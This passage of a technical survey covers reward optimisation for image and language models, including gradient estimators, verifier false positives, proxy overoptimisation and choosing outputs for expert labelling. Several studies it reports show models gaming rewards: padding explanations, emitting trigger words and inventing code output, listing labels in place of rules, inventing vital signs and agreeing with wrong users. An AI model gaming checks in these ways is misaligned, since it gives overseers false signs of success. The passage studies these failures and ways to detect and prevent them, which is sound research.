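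The two methods differed in more than the gradient estimator. ReDiF trained with a noisy sampler, while backpropagation used a deterministic one. Backpropagation also went through only the last denoising steps, as many as fit in 80 gigabytes of memory. Tighkhorshid and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures the combined effect of these differences. On ImageNet-64, ReDiF also had three times the learning rate of backpropagation and a small KL penalty. On COCO, the learning rates were equal and ReDiF had no KL penalty, so neither explains the larger gaps there.

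The results also don't show that backpropagation overfitted. With CLIP on COCO, the model trained by backpropagation had nearly the same FID as the untrained fast generator. It may have exploited the reward, or it may have learned very little. The final rewards would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison reports only image quality and diversity.

The comparison also depends on when training stops, because ReDiF exploits this reward too if it trains for too long. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used FID on held-out images to choose one training length for each dataset, 20 epochs for COCO. When they continued a run to 50 epochs, structured artefacts had appeared by epoch 35. They expect ReDiF's advantage on COCO to shrink or reverse with longer training, but the table compares the methods at only one point in training.

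### Replacing the sampled estimate with the true gradient

McAllister and colleagues changed fewer things at once. Their method starts two images from the same noise and adds small random differences during denoising. It then trains every denoising step to move in the direction ΔR·Δx, where Δx is the difference between the finished images and ΔR is the difference in their rewards.

The product ΔR·Δx is a sampled estimate of the reward gradient. If the gradient is g and the image difference is small, ΔR is approximately g·Δx. When the components of Δx are independent with variance s², the average of ΔR·Δx is therefore about s²g. To first order, moving along even a single noisy estimate raises the reward, because the change is proportional to (ΔR)².

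The researchers then replaced ΔR·Δx with the true gradient of the reward with respect to the finished image and kept the rest of the method the same. The highest score on a separate test of how well images match their prompts was 83.73, compared with 84.25 for the sampled estimate. When they also backpropagated the true gradient through the noisy sampling steps, the highest score was 68.78, lower than Flow-GRPO's 79.56.

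Using the reward's gradient therefore made little difference by itself, but differentiating through the 40-step sampler made the results much worse. The sampler added random noise, so a deterministic chain cannot explain the poor result. A likely explanation is that pathwise gradients can become very noisy over long chains.

These are the best scores during training, so they do not show how quickly each version deteriorated after its peak. McAllister and colleagues compared their sampled method with Flow-GRPO at equal reward and found that diversity fell by about the same amount in both. Their method reached high rewards much sooner, so comparing the two at equal training time would have made it look worse at preserving diversity.

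### SQDF: a gradient method designed to limit overfitting

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) respond with a gradient-based method, SQDF, in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. SQDF differentiates the reward but avoids backpropagating through the whole denoising chain.

SQDF takes a partly denoised image x_t and denoises it by one step, using the reparameterised form x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) + σ_t·ε. It then predicts the finished image, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient back through the predictor and that one step. At each step, training maximises

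γ^(t−1) · r(predicted image) − α·KL

where r is the reward and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The exact value of x_(t−1) under a KL-penalised objective would require averaging e^(r/α) over all the images that the original model could make from it. SQDF approximates this value with the reward of one predicted image.

Kang and colleagues reduce the resulting error in two ways. They use a discount γ below 1 to give less weight to early denoising steps, where predictions are poor. With γ = 0.9, the weight is 1 at the last of 50 steps and 0.006 at the first. They also make the predictions with a consistency model, which is trained to produce a clean image directly from any noise level. Separately, they use a *replay buffer* to store earlier samples so that training can reuse rare, varied and high-reward images.

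They looked for two kinds of damage. *Semantic collapse* means the content becomes unrecognisable, which they measured with scores for how well an image matches its prompt. *Diversity collapse* means the images become too similar, which they measured with average distances between images.

Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a learned aesthetic score. DRaFT and ReFL reached high rewards but lost prompt alignment and diversity. DDPO, which uses a policy gradient, never reached a comparable aesthetic score and still lost diversity rapidly. On a second reward, a human-preference score, SQDF had the best alignment and diversity at equal reward. When the researchers added KL penalties of different strengths to DDPO and DRaFT, SQDF still gave a better trade-off between reward and most other measures.

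In another experiment, the methods could query the aesthetic score only a limited number of times and could not differentiate it. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier backpropagation method with a KL penalty, trained a surrogate on the queried scores and differentiated it. PPO used the scores directly. In the table, which shows averages over three runs, SEIKO and SQDF handle the surrogate's uncertainty in the same way. ImageReward here measures how well images match their prompts.

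| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SQDF scored higher than PPO on the actual target and kept better alignment and diversity, even though only PPO trained on that target directly. SEIKO nearly matched SQDF's aesthetic score but lost much more alignment and diversity. Differentiating a learned surrogate can therefore give very different results depending on the rest of the method. The loss of alignment is not strictly surrogate overfitting, because the target measures only aesthetics.

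It is less clear which part of SQDF helped. Removing the replay buffer raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered one diversity measure from 0.58 to 0.56. The buffer may preserve diversity, or diversity may have fallen only because the reward was higher. Removing the discount also eventually gave a higher aesthetic score, but much lower alignment and diversity.

### A one-step generator trained without reward gradients

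In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (August 2026), Hwang, Han and colleagues fine-tune generators that turn noise into an image in one step. They use the same training procedure for differentiable and non-differentiable rewards.

The target is again an exponential tilt of the original distribution. Training approaches it in stages, each of which minimises

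W²/(2h) + divergence from the target

where W is the *Wasserstein distance* from the previous stage's distribution. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small h therefore keeps each stage close to the last. The program uses the reward only to weight samples by e^(βr), where a larger β puts more emphasis on the reward. In practice, it also updates the distribution that it reweights as the generator changes.

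The method still uses backpropagation, but through a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from the reward-weighted samples. The generator is updated using this network's gradient. Like LaSRO, the method therefore combines scored samples with a learned, differentiable training signal.

Hwang and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse samples, on ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. They first used a non-differentiable incompressibility reward, which is the size of the JPEG file. Their method raised it from 31.0 to 46.7 kilobytes, while DPO raised it to 37.9. Their method also had the better (lower) FID, at 27.6 against 32.9. They then used a differentiable reward that measures how well an image matches the word "red". Their method raised this score from 12.8 to 18.0, while DPO raised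 it to 16.0. But their method had the worse FID on this reward, at 59.7 against 30.5 for DPO. The original model's FID was 3.4.

A high FID is hard to interpret on such a task because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, the reward-weighted target is itself far from the original data, so moving toward it must increase FID. If a model correctly makes every image red, its images will look unlike a varied photo collection. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, increasing β from 1 to 20 raised the incompressibility reward from 1.33 to 1.62 and FID from about 5 to 57. The study shows that one procedure can improve both kinds of reward, but it does not include direct backpropagation through the differentiable ones, so it cannot show whether avoiding reward gradients reduced overfitting.

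### An experiment to isolate the cause

A direct test would vary the reward and the gradient method independently. For example, suppose a detector estimates the probability that an image contains a requested object. The indicator reward is 1 if this probability is at least 50%, and the surrogate is the probability itself. Researchers would train with each reward, once using sampling and once using backpropagation, and compare the pass rates at equal KL divergence from the original model.

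The two-prompt example shows what to expect if only the reward matters. The table gives the pass rates at a divergence of 0.22, averaged over the prompts.

| Reward | Sampling | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 93.6% | No gradient, so the model stays at 92.0% |
| Surrogate | 89.0% | 89.0% |

If backpropagation did worse than sampling when both trained a real model on the surrogate, the gradient method would matter too. Researchers could then try three changes, one at a time: adding noise to the pathwise gradient, applying the same clipping to both methods, or shortening the backward pass. All runs should use the same noisy sampler, with few enough steps to allow a full backward pass.

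The noisy sampler also makes divergence easy to measure. At each denoising step, the KL divergence between the two models is ‖μ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ²), where μ and μ_ref are their predicted means and σ is the step's noise. Summing this over the steps and averaging over samples gives the divergence between whole denoising paths. With a deterministic sampler, σ is zero, so the formula is undefined.

Equal divergence is a better basis for comparison than equal training time. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty slowed the growth of reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. Comparing at equal divergence can still disadvantage a noisy method, because random drift increases divergence without improving the reward. The experiment should therefore also compare the real pass rate at equal surrogate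 scores. *iADD* (2026) makes a similar two-way comparison for image generators, measuring diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity.

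## Does working on the distribution help when the reward itself is wrong?

Comparing pass rates treats passing the test as the goal, but a test can accept wrong outputs. For example, a program may pass every unit test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*, and a correct output that it rejects is a *false negative*. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that false positives are more closely tied to reward hacking because they earn the reward without solving the task.

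Sampling lets training optimize the test itself instead of a surrogate, but it doesn't correct a test that fails to measure what its designer wanted. The score-function gradient raises the pass rate whether the passing outputs are correct or false positives.

In the earlier example, the model gives two passing answers probabilities of 8% and 2%, and the third answer fails. Suppose the 8% answer is a false positive, so only the 2% answer is correct. Exact gradient ascent on the exact test at first raises the probability of the correct answer, which reaches 4.7% when 59% of outputs pass. It then falls to 3.2% at a pass rate of 90% and 1.1% at 99%.

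The KL-penalised optimum would keep the original ratio of four wrong outputs that pass to one correct one, so at most 20% of outputs would be correct. Evolution strategies would maximise the same flawed score and avoid the wrong answer only if small changes to the parameters disrupted it.

### When correctness falls as the pass rate rises

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives conditions for this pattern. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic checks.) It models training as *gradient flow*, which is gradient ascent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passing outputs that are false positives. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the model is correct with probability p(1 − q). Correctness falls as the pass rate rises whenever

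p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as passing outputs shift toward false positives, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass.

Whether q grows depends on how the three kinds of output share the model's parameters. Write s_F, s_C and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of false positives, correct outputs and failing outputs. The log-odds that a passing output is a false positive then change at the rate

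p(1 − p) · [(s_F − s_C)·(s_C − s_N) + q‖s_F − s_C‖²]

The first term in the brackets, *leakage*, is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over failures also favour false positives over correct outputs. The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it grows with q, because false positives contribute more to the reward gradient when they make up more of the passing samples. In the three-answer example, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the wrong answer gains share only if it starts with more than half of the passing probability. It starts with 80%, so it does gain share.

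Simulations on a simple decision problem showed the same dependence on the starting point. When 10% of passing outputs were false positives at the start, correctness and the pass rate rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The task in the language-model experiment was to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint always passed. A model with half a billion parameters was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% copied and 40% failing answers, and then with GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, 99.4% of its answers passed, but 2.2% were correct.

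Neither a developer nor a monitor could have discovered from the training logs alone that some passing answers were wrong. If every passing answer had been correct, the verifier would have returned the same rewards and the model would have received the same updates.

The paper's remedy is to audit some passing answers for true correctness. Training then adds a correction that makes the known false positives less likely, after removing any part of it that would change how fast the pass rate is rising, so that the probability the false positives lose goes to correct answers. On new prompts, 97.2% of answers were correct when every passing answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were audited. The hint made these false positives unusually uniform, which probably helped the partial audit cover them.

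### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute the true reward for every sample, which nobody can do in most tasks. A four-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determined the decision.

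The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of features that settles the decision. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with the score-function gradient, using either the exact reward or one of seven flawed versions. The exact program scored every sample in every run. The table shows the true reward on policies left out of training, with two numbers where there were two runs. Before training, the true reward on these policies was 0.731.

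| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, but does not penalise extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether each feature was cited 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
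| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features when three would have been enough. In the first run, the verifier's average score on held-out policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every sample already had the right decision, so all the samples in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

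Random noise did about as much damage as padding, but the scores from the noisy verifier also fell, so a developer would have noticed. The sufficiency verifier's scores, by contrast, were near-perfect.

The researchers also measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency verifier did so 21% of the time in a test before training, and the language-model judge did so 9% of the time in a later test on the policies used for training. The harm grew with the error rate measured in the later test. At the same error rate, the harm was 2.3 times larger for verifiers that scored explanations too high than for those that scored them too low. The outdated verifier gave scores that were far too low but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm.

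In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the sufficiency verifier always ended with a lower true reward than training on the exact one, but the gap was smaller. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. The smallest gap came from a model with weak initial training. Better initial training widened it to 0.087, so a model may need some skill before it can exploit a verifier.

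### Whether training inherits or amplifies false positives

Padding became more common during training, but in other experiments false positives stayed about as common as in the original model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

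False positives were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. About 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suites turned out to be wrong. The other failures came from problems in the tests or could not be confirmed as bugs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much worse damage. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a correct checker they had altered to accept any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the accuracies in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Training with the unaltered checker reached 85.6%. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python".

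The results differed because each word came with different behaviour. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving once every answer earned the reward. Those that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the outcome depends partly on how many prompts have a reward that accepts the same wrong answer. Prompts share the model's parameters, so an update for one prompt affects the others. Training on a prompt where the reward accepts the wrong answer raises that answer's probability, and training on a prompt where the reward rejects it lowers the probability.

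Suppose every prompt has a pass rate V, and a fraction u of prompts accept a particular wrong answer. With the average reward as the baseline, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If all prompts influence the parameters equally, the net push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At a pass rate of 50%, a wrong answer accepted on 10% of prompts gets a push of −0.4, while one accepted on 80% gets +0.3. Both values fall as the pass rate rises, so training may spread a wrong answer early on and suppress it later.

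The test used the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. Every answer was a two-digit string, so the probability of each of the 100 possible answers could be calculated exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. On average, about 13% of accepted answers were false positives at the start. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training lowered this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it was the same for all problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

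The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and five of them ended below the starting share. Larger training steps gave a clearer result, raising the share by 60 percentage points when all problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

A KL penalty removed the benefit as well as the harm. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the false-positive share at its original level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

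The researchers then compared two repairs to a verifier, each removing the same number of accepted errors, so an audit that only counts errors would rate them equally. Removing the one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered errors when training steps were small, and 38 points higher when they were larger.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree. The wrong programs in Zhang's study each passed on particular tasks, whereas the trigger words "Certainly" and "python" both worked on every prompt. But those two words had very different effects on accuracy, so the number of prompts on which an exploit works cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for the mechanism also comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has yet measured this kind of sharing in a full-sized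 language model.

### How the location of an error affects the outcome

Training can also be harmful even when there are no shared parameters or noisy gradients. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and two flawed scores, called proxies.

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
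| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A's scores are nearly correct for the common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. The average true reward starts at 0.3085. We then let the distribution move freely to the KL-penalised optimum for proxy A, which is the exponential tilt described earlier. We write λ for 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

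At λ = 6, the model gives output c 55% of the time, and the true reward is near its peak of 0.666. At λ = 20, it gives d or e 80% of the time, and the true reward has fallen to 0.398. Proxy A's average score rises from 0.300 to 0.785 and then to 0.923. Each distribution is the exact optimum for its λ, with no sampling error, so the whole decline in true reward comes from the proxy.

*Best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score, follows the same pattern. With proxy A, the true reward peaks at 0.680 when n = 8 and falls to 0.29 by n = 100, because a large sample usually contains d or e.

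Restricting the search seems like a safeguard. Wahi tries a family of distributions with one adjustable number, t, limited to values between −2 and 2. The original probabilities of a to e are multiplied by e^(−t), 1, e^t, e^(1.5t) and e^(2t). With proxy A, the best allowed setting gives a true reward of 0.603, because no allowed t puts all the probability on the rare outputs.

Proxy B reverses this result. Its largest error is on output a, which is worthless but already makes up half of the original model's outputs. The restricted search selects t = −2, which puts 92% of the probability on a and reduces the true reward to 0.042. The flexible distribution's true reward also falls from the start, but it is still 0.095 at λ = 20. A restriction helps only if it excludes the outputs that the proxy overrates.

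A KL limit has a related weakness. If the proxy's errors span a range M, the average overestimate can grow by at most M√(KL/2) relative to the original model. With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of up to 0.1, but a divergence of 2 allows an increase of 1, which is already the largest possible. The bound also doesn't limit overestimates already present in the original model's outputs.

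### Are exact checks harder to game?

*What Broke & Why* argues for using a program as the verifier wherever possible, because a program that checks whether tests pass "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". There is good evidence for this view in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by three rule-based checkers were correct. The checkers' main fault was that they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of how the answers were formatted.

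Adding a language model to recheck the rejected answers raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that language model to judge better. It made fewer mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to fool it, and the best accuracy was only 55.6%. Meaningless text fooled many such judges. In another case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as correct.

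Judges that score open-ended answers against a list of criteria have similar problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a weaker judge sharply increased that judge's scores for medical and scientific answers. Scores from a panel of stronger models rose much less and levelled off.

However, a program can be completely reliable and still check the wrong property. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a logical rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels, so trained models listed the label of each example instead of finding a rule. Training with a stricter verifier eliminated this shortcut. The stricter verifier also tested the answer on an equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of labels doesn't.

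Software tests and formal proofs leave similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

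The book lists as an advantage that a program returns the same score every time. This makes training less noisy, but a wrong output that passes once will pass every time. Random errors are less dangerous because a model can't learn to trigger them. In one experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Egashira and colleagues also tried a trigger that worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

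Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error in the reward usually matters more than how often the reward is wrong. By that standard, a reward for matching a known final answer is hard to game, because wrong answers rarely match by accident. A small test suite is easier to game, and a learned judge can sometimes be adequate, as it was in the access-control experiment.

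### Choosing which outputs to check

For many tasks, the most reliable judgement comes from an expert, who can label only a few outputs. Developers often use these labels to correct a cheap judge before training against it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the expert should label.

Labelling a sample of outputs from the original model can miss errors like those of proxy A. Output e makes up 0.5% of the original outputs, so a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of not including it. The judge can look accurate on the sample, and training can still push the model towards outputs the judge overrates.

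Let h be the true reward and r the corrected judge's score. The researchers assume that training reaches the KL-penalised optimum. They compare the resulting model with one trained on h, measuring both by true reward minus the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most

(λ/2) · C · Var(h − r)

where the variance is over the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. C is the *coverage factor*. It is the largest ratio between the probability that some possible trained model gives an output and the probability of choosing that output for labelling. If a trained model might produce an output 30% of the time and the labelling distribution includes it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 300.

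*Envelope sampling* minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose there are three outputs and two plausible models, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The highest values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, which rescale to 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44. The coverage factor is 1.8, the lowest of any labelling distribution.

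The researchers treat a reward as plausible if it is close enough to the current judge's score. The envelope then has a simple form. A developer trains a model against the flawed judge, samples from it, and keeps rarer outputs with a higher probability than common ones. The first round of training exposes errors that the judge would reward, and the expert labels them before the final round. LaSRO, described earlier, also collects new scores on the outputs that training favours, but repeatedly.

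In one test, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A language-model judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs, even invented ones. The researchers labelled eight notes, used another model to rewrite the judge's instructions based on those labels, and trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and a separate quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With notes from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and the quality score rose to 0.658. The repair therefore kept training from making the notes much worse, but they were barely better than before training. A stronger language model supplied both the labels and the quality scores, so the test does not show that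 doctors would agree.

The other test concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a false belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement, and the KL-penalised optimum for the judge's score raised that rate to 37.7%.

After 256 labels on answers sampled from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on correct answers. After 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Finding all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. The experiment used a directly calculated optimum instead of a trained model, and each label corrected the judge on that answer only. It therefore tests the choice of which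 answers to label, but not how well a judge would generalise from those labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried labelling samples from the model trained on the flawed judge without favouring the rarer ones. This was not enough when the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts, since the most overrated ones made up most of the sample. The guarantee for the envelope assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which a developer usually cannot verify. If the judge is badly wrong about an output that neither the original model nor the model trained on the judge is likely to produce, the expert may never label it.

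## What can be done when almost no sample passes?

Sampling with a pass-or-fail reward works only if some samples pass, and on hard tasks almost none do. In the threshold example with the mean output at θ = −4, about 3 outputs in 100,000 pass, so a batch of 1,000 samples has a 3% chance of containing a success. Batches without a success give a gradient estimate of zero, and a batch with one success gives an estimate about 32 times too large. These errors average out, but bringing the standard error down to the size of the slope takes about 32,000 samples, compared with six at θ = −1.

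A smoothed surrogate does much better when almost no sample passes. The sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has a positive slope at every failing output, so the pathwise estimate reaches the same relative precision with a single sample. The surrogate's slope has the right sign, though the wrong size. The strongest objection to sampling with an indicator reward is that an unbiased estimate is of little use when drawing enough samples takes too much compute.

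GRPO has the same problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, then in a group of eight answers, all eight fail 92% of the time. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update.

### The average gradient shrinks too

More samples reduce the noise, but the true gradient may also be tiny. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient of a prompt's expected reward has a length of at most

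6Lγ · s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs, L is the output length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network responds to its parameters. For a pass-or-fail reward, s = √(p(1 − p)), which approaches zero as the pass rate p does. The bound also applies to graded rewards. If all the likely outputs score about 0.4, the gradient is small even though 0.4 is far from the maximum.

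The earlier model that answers "7" or "8" shows how much this slows training. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, and time is measured so that a slope of 1 would move θ by 1 per unit, the model takes 158 units to reach a 50% pass rate from 0.7% (θ = −5) and about 22,000 from 0.005% (θ = −10).

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce known correct answers, takes 6 and 11 units. It follows the slope of log p, which is 1 − p, so the slope is close to 1 when the model is usually wrong. Razin and colleagues proved a similar gap for simple linear models. Dividing the exact gradient by s, as GRPO does, would cut the 22,000 units to about 300. In practice, however, GRPO estimates the gradient from a group of samples, and the estimate is zero if none of them passes.

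They also tested the effect without sampling noise, using small classifiers with so few labels that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They trained the classifiers to give several random labels for each input, then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was not among those the classifier had learned. On those inputs, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

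In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. Reinforcement learning changed these prompts' rewards less than it changed those of other prompts. On two of the three datasets, the model, T5, often continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task.

### Why a more accurate reward can teach more slowly

A pass-or-fail test with a tiny pass rate is an accurate reward with very little variance. In the sequel *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can learn more slowly from such a reward than from a much less accurate one. They measured accuracy by how often a reward model ranks two outputs in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

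Suppose a language model usually gives one of three answers, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and uses the rest of its range for answers the language model almost never gives. It ranks every pair correctly but gives almost no gradient. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It puts the best two in the wrong order, but training on it quickly moves the language model away from the worst answer.

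The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model as the true reward. The researchers trained five other reward models to imitate it. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale. The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did.

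Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the model's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. Variance and accuracy combined had a correlation of 0.94. These results come from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

Training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward during the first couple of passes. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner for models trained on the learned rewards, and sometimes fell. The best reward model also depended on the starting model, since a reward can distinguish between one model's likely outputs but not another's.

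### Differentiating a smooth reward and scoring with one

A "smoother" reward can mean two things. One is a surrogate reward that training differentiates through the output. The other is *partial credit*, which scores failing outputs by how close they came to passing. Training can use these scores just to compare samples, without differentiating the reward, so it keeps the score-function gradient and works on text.

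Partial credit is enough to solve the sampling problem at θ = −4, without differentiating the score S(x). If we score each sample with S(x) and subtract the average score, we need about six samples instead of 32,000 to bring the standard error down to the size of the slope.

The estimate is now unbiased for the average of S, not for the pass probability. If the sigmoid is too wide, an unreliable model can still score higher than one that always passes narrowly, as with models A and B earlier.

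### HERO: partial credit kept below a pass

A learned reward model can give partial credit when there is no natural way to measure how far an answer is from correct. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with a mathematics verifier. The paper first compares the two on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones. At a low acceptance threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

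Their method, HERO, lets the verifier divide each group of answers into accepted and rejected ones. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow range. If u is an answer's position between the lowest score (0) and the highest (1) in its part, the reward is

−α + 2αu for a rejected answer

1 − β + 2βu for an accepted answer

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never place a rejected answer above an accepted one. If a group has four rejected answers with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, their rewards are −0.05, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.05. The verifier alone would give all four a reward of zero.

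HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − m)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt, and m is its running average. The main description uses weights from 0.5 to 2 with k = 5, while the appendix lists 0.4 to 3 with k = 6. The program multiplies every reward in the group by w. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation would cancel w, so the weighting has an effect only if training omits that division or applies w after it.

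The researchers trained two models on easy-to-verify problems, hard-to-verify problems, or an equal mixture of both. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy (%) on four easy-to-verify tests, then on two hard-to-verify tests. A language model judged the answers to the hard-to-verify tests. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 48.2 and 47.1, and the OctoThinker model scored 33.3 and 27.0.

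| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
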